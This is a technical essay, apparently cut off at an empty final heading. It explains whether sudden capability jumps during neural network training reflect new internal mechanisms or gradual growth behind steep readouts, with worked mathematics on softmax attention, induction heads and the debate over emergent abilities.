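# Internal thresholds in neural network training: new mechanisms or gradual growth?

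## Two readings of a sudden improvement during training

A neural network can fail at a task for most of a training run and then begin to succeed over a short stretch of training. Some researchers think such jumps happen because a new mechanism has formed inside the network, while others think something had been growing there all along and has only now grown enough to affect performance.

### How a network trains

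A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest version of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Training starts with random weights. At each step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs were, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss on that token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.05 when p is 0.95.

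Each training step changes the weights only a little. An improvement is "sudden" if it takes up a small share of the steps, and the suddenness must come from the way many small changes combine or the way researchers measure the result. To follow a run, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A plateau is a stretch in which the loss barely changes. The loss curve is a poor guide to particular skills because it averages over all kinds of text. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) split the loss into components and found sudden drops for particular grammatical constructions whose ordinary loss curves were smooth.

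The calculation runs through layers, each working on the numbers produced by the layer before it. Most language models are transformers, a design whose layers contain attention heads. At each position in the text, a head gives every token so far an attention score. A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one, and the head passes on information from each token in proportion to its attention weight. The network computes attention weights afresh for every text, while its trained weights stay fixed. After the last layer, the network produces a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A circuit is a set of weights and units that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-studied circuit contains an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier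 occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, give a clear case of a jump. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints at every 1,000 steps for most of a 143,000-step run. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs at each size from different random starting points. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. In the run they plotted, the probability of the right digit stayed very small until one checkpoint and was high at the next. The timing of the jump varied from run to run. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes solved the task by the end, while some of the smaller models never did.

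One reading of that curve is internal reorganization, in which the network now computes its answer in a different way rather than doing more of the same computation. The other is thresholded readout, in which a quantity grows smoothly but the measured result is a steep function of it, so the result jumps.

### A steep function outside the network

Thresholded readout is easiest to understand when the steep function is in the grading rule. Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer and is graded by exact match, meaning the model gets a point only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰.

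| Per-token accuracy p | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact-match score p¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The step from 0.5 to 0.8 is the largest gain in per-token accuracy in the table, but it raises the exact-match score by only about 11 points. The much smaller step from 0.90 to 0.95 raises it by 25. The slope of p¹⁰ is 10p⁹, which is about 0.02 at p = 0.5 and about 3.9 at p = 0.9, so the same small improvement raises the score nearly 200 times as much late in training as early on. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.001 will score zero about nine times in ten and appear to have no ability at all. Yet nothing special happened inside the model at any value of p, and the middle column, which gives partial credit, falls in a straight line as p rises.

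This arithmetic became famous through a dispute about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones scored well above it. They compared separate models of increasing size, not one model during training, but the same measurement question arises in both cases. For three-digit addition, the standard example, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite accuracies of 1% for a model with six billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains, but they thought this explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct.

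A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the warning into a general account in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They derived the p-to-the-power-L formula for an answer of L tokens, and conceded that real errors are not independent. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct them, the jumps became smooth curves. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the abilities that an earlier annotator had marked as emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They also produced jumps deliberately, using image-compressing networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. These networks seemed to acquire an ability abruptly when the score counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff. They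 did not claim that the choice of measure explains every jump.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which of the others reflect a real internal change. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) complicates both positions. Across many runs of the same model, results fell into separate clusters of success and failure even under a continuous loss, while the share of successful runs rose gradually with size.

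### Steep functions inside the network

Replacing an all-or-nothing score with a continuous one does not always remove the sudden improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), the probability of the correct choice on two multiple-choice benchmarks turned upward at the same point as accuracy did. But a probability can also rise suddenly when the underlying change is gradual, because softmax, which computes it from the logits, is steep over part of its range. A logit that climbs at a constant rate can therefore produce a probability that stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off near one.

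The usual next step is to look further inside the network. Baherwani and colleagues recorded each head's attention weights on the prompt in the first checkpoint that solved a task. They then imposed those weights, one head at a time, on the checkpoint just before it, and selected the 16 heads whose weights raised the probability of the right answer most. With the selected patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. This shows that the change in attention was enough to produce most of the jump, and that the rest of the network could already use these patterns before its heads produced them.

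Baherwani and colleagues attribute the jump to the abrupt learning of attention patterns, but the transplant is also consistent with gradual growth. An attention pattern is the output of a softmax, so it could change quickly even if the attention scores had risen slowly for thousands of steps. The two checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, so comparing them cannot show how the change unfolded between them. Wei and Schaeffer were divided over the same two readings, but there the grader, rather than the softmax, could have turned gradual growth into a jump.

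The reverse can happen too. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually acquire induction-like behaviour and their contributions roughly add up, yet the total effect on performance is sharp. Gradual growth and a sudden transition are then both accurate descriptions, depending on whether one examines individual heads or measures their combined effect. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the two readings are compatible. A network may learn several prerequisites gradually and then combine them into a new circuit, and a pass-or-fail benchmark may still show only the last step.

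Looking inside the network therefore answers the question only if we know how its steep parts affect the quantities that pass through them. They can do so in at least three ways.

A threshold inside a network can make gradual growth look sudden, much as one outside it can. In Zhao's minimal formula, a hidden score z grows with training time or model size s as z = a ln s + b, where a and b are constant, and success appears only when z exceeds a threshold τ. The visible result jumps from 0 to 1 at s = e^((τ−b)/a), although z grows smoothly throughout. An ordinary example is a model that always outputs its most probable token. If the right answer's logit starts 2 points below that of a wrong answer and gains 0.1 on it every 1,000 steps, the output flips at step 20,000, although the computation is almost the same just before and just after. The gradual reading is strongest when researchers can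 identify the hidden quantity and show that it grew smoothly.

In self-reinforcing growth, by contrast, the internal quantity itself speeds up, because its rate of growth rises with its size. If a circuit starts with a strength of 0.001 and doubles every 100 steps, it reaches 0.03 after 500 steps, 0.51 after 900 and 1.02 after 1,000, so it gains half of its final strength in the last tenth of the time. Such growth is natural in layered networks, where a signal must pass through several weights in turn and the training signal for each weight depends on the size of the others. A perfect view of the weights would show a real burst, but it would also show that the circuit existed in weak form from the first step and that its strength followed a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Whether this counts as the formation of something new is much less clear than it is for the logits.

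In a change of preferred state, training or the data stops favouring one solution and starts favouring another. Suppose a network can store answers in a lookup table, which needs one unit per training example, or compute them by a rule, which always needs 100 units. Below 100 examples the table needs fewer units, and above 100 the rule does. Both requirements vary smoothly with the amount of data, but the solution that needs fewer units changes abruptly. Zhao describes the training-time version with a landscape that has two valleys, one for memorizing and one for generalizing. As training smoothly reshapes the landscape, the valley that was lower becomes the higher one, and the favoured value of the order parameter (the number that summarises which state the network is in) jumps.

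This is the closest of the three to internal reorganization, since the network ends up computing its answers in a different way. Still, a switch in which solution has the lower loss does not by itself change any weights. The network may keep the higher-loss solution for a long time, and it may have had a weak version of the other one well before the switch. Both possibilities matter for grokking, in which a network performs well on new data only long after it has fitted its training data.

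The answer matters to anyone who wants to know before the end of training whether a model will acquire a dangerous ability. If a smoothly changing quantity lies behind a steep readout, researchers can measure and extrapolate it. If a circuit's growth reinforces itself, they get a warning only if they can detect the circuit while it is still tiny. If one preferred state replaces another, the measures they usually track may give no warning. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Schaeffer and colleagues devised their smooth measures after others had already seen the jumps, and that finding the right measure in advance is harder.

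Internal measurements can predict when small models will acquire a capability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 identical two-layer transformers from different random starts and watched for an attention head that attends to the preceding token, a known building block of the induction circuit. The head's appearance predicted when each model would acquire induction, with a median lead of 975 steps, about 15% of the run, compared with 50 steps for the best rule based on the training loss. Howe then built an artificial language in which the head was useful for another purpose, and trained ten models that could not acquire induction. The head appeared in all ten, so the method falsely predicted induction each time.

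## How softmax attention turns a growing score into a switch

The steepness of softmax determines whether steadily growing attention scores can produce a jump as abrupt as the one in Pythia. A single head is simple enough that we can calculate this exactly.

### From score to weight

At each position in a text, a transformer stores a vector, a list of numbers that describes the token there and its context. An attention head multiplies every vector by three trained matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute a token's attention score, the head multiplies the current position's query and the token's key entry by entry, adds up the products and, in the usual design, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The scores of all the tokens determine what the head passes on to the current position.

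Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives the attention weights. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. If the three values were the single numbers 10, 4 and −2, the head would output 6.65 + 0.98 − 0.18 = 7.45. Only differences between scores affect the weights, because adding 5 to all three scores multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by the total.

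### The width of the switch

Now suppose that one token in the text is useful and N others are not. Give the useful token the score s and all the others a score of 0. Its attention weight is

w = e^s / (e^s + N).

At s = 0 the head spreads its attention evenly, so with N = 1,000 other tokens the useful token gets about 0.1% of it. Its weight reaches one half when e^s = N, or s = ln N, which is about 6.9 here. The threshold exists because there are many useless tokens, though each has a low score.

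Rearranging the formula gives s = ln N + ln(w/(1−w)). The last term is −2.2 at a weight of 10% and +2.2 at 90%, so the score must rise by about 4.4 to take the weight from 10% to 90%, whatever N is. A longer text moves the curve of weight against score to the right without making it steeper. This can turn a trained head off, since a score of 9.1 gives a weight of 90% among 1,000 other tokens, 47% among 10,000 and 8% among 100,000. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that, with enough tokens, every softmax head must spread its attention out, even if it was sharply focused at the lengths it saw in training.

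Mathematicians nevertheless speak of a phase transition here. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each token's score for itself exceeds its scores for all other tokens by the same gap, which grows with a multiplier. As the text gets longer, attention stays spread almost evenly if the gap is below ln n, where n is the number of tokens, and collapses onto a single token if the gap is above it. This threshold is the same midpoint as before. The change is an exact jump only for infinitely long texts. As a fraction of the midpoint, the 10-to-90% width is 4.4/ln n, which shrinks toward zero very slowly, from 0.64 for a thousand tokens to 0.32 for a million.

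Scores are divided by a number called the temperature before softmax, usually the square root of the key length (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2024, *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*). The formula for w takes scores after that division. Dividing them by a further factor τ moves the midpoint to τ ln N and changes the width to 4.4τ, so a lower temperature gives a steeper curve. With N = 1,000, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 moves the midpoint from 6.9 to 3.5 and narrows the width from 4.4 to 2.2. Because both shrink in proportion, a score that climbs at a constant rate spends the same share of its climb inside the switch. Training can also change the effective temperature, because the length of the query vector multiplies every score (*QUEST*, 2026).

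### A score that grows steadily

Let N be 1,000 and let the score start at zero and rise by 0.001 at every training step. The weight reaches 10% near step 4,711, 50% near step 6,908 and 90% near step 9,105. The curve bends gradually. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 4,394 steps, almost half of the training up to that point, and someone who saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would have four or five from that period.

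A faster-growing score would shorten both the rise and the plateau that precedes it. To fit the whole rise between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the score would have to gain at least 0.0044 a step. At that rate, a score starting at zero would reach an attention weight of 90% in under 2,100 steps. A score that starts level with the others and grows at a constant rate therefore cannot produce a wait of tens of thousands of steps followed by a rise within 1,000. This counts against the simplest gradual account of the Pythia jump, in which scores rose slowly and evenly for thousands of steps and softmax turned that growth into a jump.

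### A score trained through the softmax

Gradient descent has no reason to raise a score by a fixed amount per step. It moves the score in proportion to how much the loss would fall if the score were slightly higher. That quantity is the product of two slopes, the change in the loss per unit of weight and the change in the weight per unit of score. The second slope is

dw/ds = w(1−w).

It is largest, at 0.25, when the weight is one half, and it is close to zero when the weight is close to 0 or 1. Assume for now that every extra unit of weight lowers the loss by the same amount. The score then obeys

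ds/dt = k·w(1−w),

where t is time and the constant k combines the learning rate with the benefit per unit of weight. At the start w(1−w) is about 0.001, so the score moves roughly 250 times more slowly than it will at the midpoint. A small weight means that the loss hardly responds to the score, and a loss that hardly responds leaves the score almost where it was.

Putting the formula for w into this equation and rearranging gives

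k dt = (e^s/N + 2 + N·e^(−s)) ds,

and integrating from s = 0 at t = 0 gives

e^s/N + 2s − N·e^(−s) + N − 1/N = kt.

For N = 1,000 the two kinds of growth compare as follows.

| Attention weight | Score s | Steady growth: step | Trained through softmax: kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.70 | 695 | 502 |
| 1% | 2.31 | 2,313 | 906 |
| 10% | 4.71 | 4,711 | 1,000.5 |
| 50% | 6.91 | 6,908 | 1,013.8 |
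| 90% | 9.11 | 9,105 | 1,027.1 |
| 99% | 11.50 | 11,503 | 1,122.0 |

The trained score takes 1,000.5 units of time to bring the weight to 10% and only another 26.6 to bring it to 90%. If k is 0.1 per step, the weight passes 10% at about step 10,005 and 90% at about step 10,271, so the head could easily look useless at one checkpoint and finished at the next, 1,000 steps later. The weight grows faster than exponentially. Exponential growth would double it at regular intervals, but the first doubling takes about 500 units, the second 250 and the third 125.

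The wait before the rise grows with the length of the text and is close to N units, while the rise from 10% to 90% always takes 26.6 units. The rise therefore accounts for 22% of the time needed to reach 90% when N is 100, 2.6% when N is 1,000 and 0.03% when N is 100,000. For the steady score, the shares are 65%, 48% and 32%.

The steep function alone gives a mild switch, and the gradient that passes back through it makes the switch sharp. The gradual reading needs a smoothly growing quantity behind a thresholded readout, and the attention score was the natural candidate. But once training acts on the score through the softmax, the score gains 0.7 in the first 500 units and 4.4 in the 27 units of the burst. Its growth is self-reinforcing rather than steady, and the burst appears in the score as well as in the weight. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*,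 find a related contrast as the amount of training data grows, where softmax attention jumps to a copying pattern that linear attention approaches gradually.

The assumption about the loss matters as much as the softmax. If the head were the network's only source for the answer, and the probability of the right answer were simply w, the loss would be −ln w. Its slope grows as the weight shrinks, which cancels the factor w and leaves ds/dt = k(1−w). The score would then climb at a nearly constant rate from the first step, and the weight would go from 10% at kt = 4.8 to 90% at kt = 18.1, without a clear plateau. In a transformer, a head's output usually adds to logits that other parts of the network also influence, so a tiny weight barely changes the loss. We should therefore expect plateaus in transformers, but softmax attention does not produce them under every loss.

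The table also shows the burst ending. Above the midpoint the factor 1−w shrinks, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as long as going from 0.1% to 1%. *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (Le, Lok and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar slowdown for a softmax head that estimates a cut-off point from labelled examples. The head starts out fairly concentrated, so it has no initial plateau. The scale of its scores then grows only as the fourth root of training time, so each doubling takes about sixteen times as long as the one before.

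### Evidence for the long wait

The one-score model makes two testable predictions. The wait should grow in proportion to the number of competing tokens, N, and fall exponentially as the starting score rises. For a starting score s₀, the wait is about N·e^(−s₀). With N = 1,000, a run that starts at zero would jump at about 1,000 units, one that starts at +0.7 at about 500, and one that starts at −0.7 at about 2,000.

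Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, studied a head that must find, among N labelled items, the one that matches a target, and copy its label. In their simplified model, the matching item's weight is e^β/(e^β + N − 1), where β is its score. A second trained number sets how strongly the head copies the label. The predicted wait is N·√(2π)·e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the starting score, so it differs from the one-score version only by a constant factor. They then trained an actual one-layer transformer about 100 times at each of several values of N. The median time to 95% accuracy rose linearly with N, and some runs took far longer than the median, as expected from the exponential dependence on β₀. Small differences at the start may therefore be part of why the Pythia runs jumped at such different steps.

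Copying strength also has to be learned, which changes the explanation of the plateau. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies a head that receives a sequence of random tokens and whose correct output depends only on the last one. In the paper's equations, the score's growth rate contains the same factor w(1−w), multiplied by a term that is zero until the network has begun to learn what to do with the token's value. The value matrix therefore improves first, while attention is still even, and the score starts to move only afterward. Better attention then gives the value matrix a cleaner training signal, and improvements in the value matrix strengthen the score's training signal. In simulations, the plateau's duration grew almost exactly in proportion to sequence length and to the square root of the token vectors' dimension. Repeating the useful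 token B times in the sequence shortened the plateau about B-fold, as expected if its duration depends on the ratio of useless to useful tokens.

In the simple model, the plateau grows in proportion to sequence length. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on a more realistic version of the task, the jump remained, but the plateau grew as the 0.8 power of sequence length. One reason for such differences is the optimizer. Most transformers are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so a tiny gradient that keeps pointing the same way can still produce steps of normal size. In the extreme case, Adam would make the self-reinforcing score grow at a steady rate. Zucchet and colleagues still saw sharp transitions with Adam, but replacing Adam with plain gradient descent delayed the transitions considerably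 and made the delay depend more strongly on task difficulty.

Gradient measurements and a temperature experiment both link the plateau to the flat part of the softmax curve. Hoffmann and colleagues trained image transformers to compare two digits and use the result to decide which of two pictures to classify. Before the jump, the gradients reaching the first layer's query and key matrices were three to ten times smaller than those reaching its value matrix. Only the query and key matrices get their gradients through the softmax, and Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the small gradients to nearly even attention over the digits. Lowering the softmax temperature made the jump happen earlier.

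The other evidence comes from experiments that add a bonus to the right tokens' scores before softmax. In the formula, a bonus of 3 shortens the wait about twentyfold because the head no longer starts on the flat part of the curve. Baherwani and colleagues tried this on a task in which each cell of a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Without a bonus, the plateau lengthened in proportion to the row's length, and at 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. Evidently the rest of the computation was easy to learn, and the long plateaus were spent finding where to attend.

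### Scores, weights and loss as measurements

If a head's score grows steadily during training, its plot is a straight line. The plot of the attention weight is an S-shaped curve spread over about half the run, and the loss curve is the same shape upside down. People looking at different plots would disagree about whether anything had happened at a particular moment, but none of them would call the change sudden.

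If training acts through the softmax, all three see a burst, but they differ in how much warning they get. When the weight reaches 1%, at 906 units, the score is already a quarter of the way to its value when the weight is 90%. The weight still looks flat on an ordinary axis, and if random variation in the loss is 1% of the eventual improvement, the loss shows no detectable change. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) reports this behaviour in shallow transformers learning algorithmic tasks, where attention moves towards the right pattern while the loss is still on its plateau.

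Because ln(w/(1−w)) equals s − ln N, anyone who has saved the attention weights can calculate the useful token's score relative to its competitors. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows one head in a language model with 160 million parameters, whose performance on a test fell below chance early in training and then recovered. The head's attention weight on one token, the second mention in the prompt, was 0.047 at step 512, 0.021 at step 1,000, 0.009 at step 2,000 and 0.849 at step 3,000. The formula converts these weights to relative scores of −3.0, −3.8, −4.7 and +1.7.

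The relative score thus fell by 1.7 over the first 1,500 steps and then rose by 6.4 over the next 1,000. These figures are approximate, because weights averaged over several prompts do not convert exactly into an average score, and two checkpoints are not enough to tell whether the score rose evenly or in a burst between them. Still, the usual defence of gradual growth, that the weight jumped but the score did not, looks wrong for this head. The gain also may not last. In a model with 410 million weights, the corresponding share reached 0.722 at step 3,000 but had dropped to 0.336 by the end of training.

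Many studies report attention weights, or numbers computed from them, but not the scores. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, tracked four progress measures in a network with two chained attention layers, and three of them are shares of attention. In a separate experiment with known correct patterns, Baherwani and colleagues followed the entropy of each head's weights, which measures how evenly the head spreads its attention. The loss and the entropy of two heads dropped together, which they take as a sign that the heads learned the pattern abruptly. But entropy is a late indicator. In the model with N = 1,000, it has fallen by only about 5% by the time the useful token's weight has grown a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The simultaneous drops therefore show that attention and loss changed together, but not how long the scores had been changing.

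Engineers usually log attention scores to monitor training stability. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) plots the largest score alongside the loss because very large scores are associated with training failures. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), which proposes a way to limit scores, shows the largest score rising more and more slowly until it levels off. That smooth curve is weak evidence that useful scores grow smoothly. The maximum doesn't identify which token or prompt produced it, and a large score doesn't raise a token's attention weight if the other scores are just as large. A better measure is the gap between the right token's score and the combined level of its competitors.

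### What the one-score model leaves out

In a real head the competitors' scores also change. The useful token's weight depends on s − ln C, where C is the sum of the competitors' exponentials, so it can rise because s grows or because the competitors' scores fall. One strong competitor can matter as much as a thousand weak ones. Transformers often develop attention sinks, which are heads that send most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) counts a head as a sink when the first token gets more than 90% of the weight. If one of the thousand competitors already has 90% of the attention, the useful token needs a score of about 9.2 instead of 6.9 to reach a weight of one half. Baherwani and colleagues found that sinks form gradually during training, and they had to filter out heads that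 were turning into sinks before they could identify heads with a task-related pattern.

The competitors in a real text also have different scores. Hayase and Karakida (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the number of competitors close to the top score determines how much the scores must be magnified before attention concentrates. For the equal competitors used here, the magnification must grow like ln N. Chen and colleagues show that it need only grow like the square root of ln N if the scores are random draws from a bell curve. The threshold therefore depends on both the head and the text, so the same checkpoint can be above it for one prompt and below it for another.

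Another simplification in the model is that training adjusts the score directly. A real score is the product of a query and a key, and training adjusts both. If both grew in size at a steady rate, the score would grow as the square of training time. With N = 1,000, the rise from 10% to 90% would then take up the last 28% of the time needed to reach 90%, instead of the last 48%, which is sharper but still far from a jump.

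Several heads usually learn at once. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained transformers to predict tokens that depended on several groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. At first all the heads concentrated on the most informative group. Later they specialised, and the network learned in separate stages, one group at a time. The weight of any single head would then understate what the network had learned, and a head could change its pattern because another head had already taken over its task.

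The last omission is noise. Each training step uses a different batch of examples, so the score also moves at random, and on the plateau the steady push on it is so weak that the random movement may dominate. In the one-score model, a chance drift of 0.7 early in training halves or doubles the remaining wait, depending on its direction. Random variation in the data can also supply the initial push. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, each context has a random mixture of two labels, and because the mixture includes the target's own match, the more common label is slightly more likely to be the right one. Spreading attention evenly over the context is therefore slightly useful from the start, which gives training a direction. When they forced every context to contain equal numbers of the two labels, that push disappeared, and many runs never learned to find the match.

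## Chains of attention layers and the sudden formation of induction heads

An induction head's attention scores depend partly on the attention weights of a head in an earlier layer, so one softmax is nested inside another. As a result, training can stall in more places than it can with a single head, and it can speed up in more ways once learning starts.

### What the two heads do

Suppose a text contains "Doctor Okafor" and, some lines later, "Doctor" again, and that each word is one token. A network with an induction head predicts "Okafor", even if that name never appeared in its training data. It does this in four operations:

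1. In the earlier layer, a head working at "Okafor" attends to the token just before it, "Doctor". It needs only position to know where to look.
2. The head writes the content of "Doctor" into the vector at "Okafor", in a part of the vector that does not overlap with the part storing "Okafor" itself.
3. In the later layer, the induction head, working at the second "Doctor", looks for a token whose stored predecessor matches "Doctor". It finds "Okafor".
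4. The induction head copies "Okafor" to the current position, which raises that token's logit.

Researchers call the earlier head a previous-token head. One ordinary layer is not enough, because an attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions, and the vector at "Okafor" contains no information about the word before it until an earlier head adds it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and saw induction heads form abruptly. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, as the loss on a text's 50th token minus the loss on its 500th. The difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and then stayed there. The heads formed during this rise, when the loss curve also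 had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump and never learned much in context.

Olsson and colleagues then let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, so that a single layer could do the previous-token head's work. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is better evidence linking in-context learning to the two-step chain than removing an induction head from a finished model, which, as Barez and colleagues point out, shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint. It does not explain why the chain forms so suddenly.

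### A task with eight pairs and 32 labels

Reddy built a task small enough to analyse. The input is a series of N item–label pairs followed by a target item, and the network must give the target's label. (N now counts pairs, not competing tokens.) Items belong to classes, each class has one of L labels, and at least one item in the series belongs to the target's class. Normally N = 8 and L = 32, so an input has 17 tokens. To measure in-context learning, Reddy gave random labels to classes the network had never seen, so the network could succeed only by finding the matching item in the series. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier that gives each of the 32 labels a probability.

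Accuracy on new classes rose slowly and then jumped. Reddy tracked four progress measures in six runs and aligned the runs at the point where accuracy passed 50%. Two measures changed during the slow phase: the probability that the network predicts one of the labels in the series, and the target's total attention to those labels. The other two, which track the induction head, stayed low until the jump: each label's attention to the item before it, and the target's attention to the correct label.

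The target's growing attention to labels looks like a stepping stone, but it wasn't one. Reddy made a stripped-down network in which three adjustable scores control all the attention, and fixed at zero the score that draws the target to labels in general. The jump remained. That left two attention scores and a classifier, which Reddy condensed into one formula:

loss = ln(1 + (N−1)e^(−z) + (L−N)e^(−z′))

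z = ξ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

z′ = ξe^y/(e^y + 2N)

y = αe^β₁/(e^β₁ + N)

The three trained numbers are β₁, α and ξ. The score β₁ controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, and the fraction in the last line is the resulting attention weight. α controls how strongly the target responds to a match, and y is the correct label's resulting score in the second layer. In the classifier, ξ is how much more strongly the output for a label responds to that label's own vector than to another label's. The correct label's lead, in logits, is z over the seven other labels in the series and z′ over the 24 labels that are absent.

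All three numbers start at zero, so the loss starts at ln(1 + 7 + 24) = ln 32, or 3.47, the same as guessing among 32 labels. While attention is even, the target receives an average of all 17 tokens. The correct label then has no lead over the other seven (z = 0), but all eight lead the absent ones by ξ/17. Raising ξ therefore makes the network more likely to name one of the labels it has just seen. A network that did this perfectly would have an accuracy of 1/8 instead of 1/32 and a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. The loss can't go lower without useful attention, and a long plateau would lie at this value.

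### Why the attention layers wait for the classifier

Write q for the first layer's attention weight, e^β₁/(e^β₁ + N), and G for the fall in loss per unit of y. By the chain rule, gradient descent gives

growth rate of α = q·G

growth rate of β₁ = α·q(1−q)·G.

G is ξ times a positive factor. Since ξ starts at zero, G does too, and neither attention score moves. Only the classifier changes at first, with ξ growing at (L−N)/(L(2N+1)) = 24/(32 × 17) = 0.044 per unit of time. As ξ rises, α begins to grow, and as α rises, so does β₁. Early in training, ξ grows in proportion to time t, α to t² and β₁ to t⁴.

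The feedback also runs the other way. Sharper attention gives the correct label a larger lead for the same ξ, so the classifier's own growth rate rises, from 0.044 to a peak of about 0.34. Solving the three equations numerically, with the same learning rate for each number, gives this history:

| Time | ξ (classifier) | α (match) | β₁ (previous token) | Attention to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
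| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.9% | 3.47 |
| 50 | 2.20 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 6.1% | 3.37 |
| 80 | 3.61 | 1.02 | 0.45 | 6.9% | 3.28 |
| 90 | 4.18 | 1.54 | 0.98 | 8.4% | 3.18 |
| 94 | 4.48 | 1.98 | 1.52 | 11% | 3.04 |
| 96 | 4.72 | 2.43 | 2.07 | 17% | 2.74 |
| 98 | 5.19 | 3.51 | 3.20 | 47% | 1.35 |
| 100 | 5.77 | 4.48 | 3.90 | 75% | 0.35 |

The loss falls by 0.3 in the first 90 units of time and by 2.8 in the next ten. By time 80, the classifier's number has moved 63% of the way to its value at time 100, while the loss has fallen by 6% of its total drop.

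Some of this abruptness is thresholded readout, since the formula is a steep function of all three numbers. If each number rose in a straight line from zero to its value at time 100, the loss would take about 48 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its total fall, compared with about 8 in the actual solution. The nested softmaxes alone would therefore spread the fall over about half the run, and it becomes about six times as steep because the parts speed one another up.

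The table also shows that the loss never comes near ln 8 and is still above 3 when the attention scores start to grow rapidly. With the attention scores fixed at zero, the classifier would need about 3,600 units to come within 0.1 of ln 8, because its lead over the absent labels is divided by 17. A plateau at ln 8 therefore requires output layers that learn the shortcut much faster than they do in this formula. Reddy's full network, which has a larger classifier, had a longer slow phase than the stripped-down version.

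### Removing the shortcut

In Reddy's account, the network first learns to name any label from the series, and this easy, nearly useless skill starts the formation of the induction head. To test this, Reddy set L = N = 8, so that every label appears once in every series and naming one of them is no better than guessing. Two of the six runs learned the full solution, while the other four improved slowly and settled on a worse one.

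One reason is that the classifier's starting growth rate, (L−N)/(L(2N+1)), is zero when L = N, so nothing moves at the origin. Near the origin, the loss depends on the product of α and ξ, and each grows at a rate proportional to the other. If both are slightly positive, they grow towards the induction head, but if both are slightly negative, they fall towards the poor solution. Even when training reaches the induction head, it takes much longer than when L is larger than N.

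Six runs is a small sample, and cutting the labels from 32 to 8 also changes the task in other ways. But Reddy found more generally that the full network learned the in-context solution reliably when L exceeded N and unreliably when they were equal. Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network also learned it unreliably when every context contained equal numbers of the two labels.

### Fixing parts of the network during training

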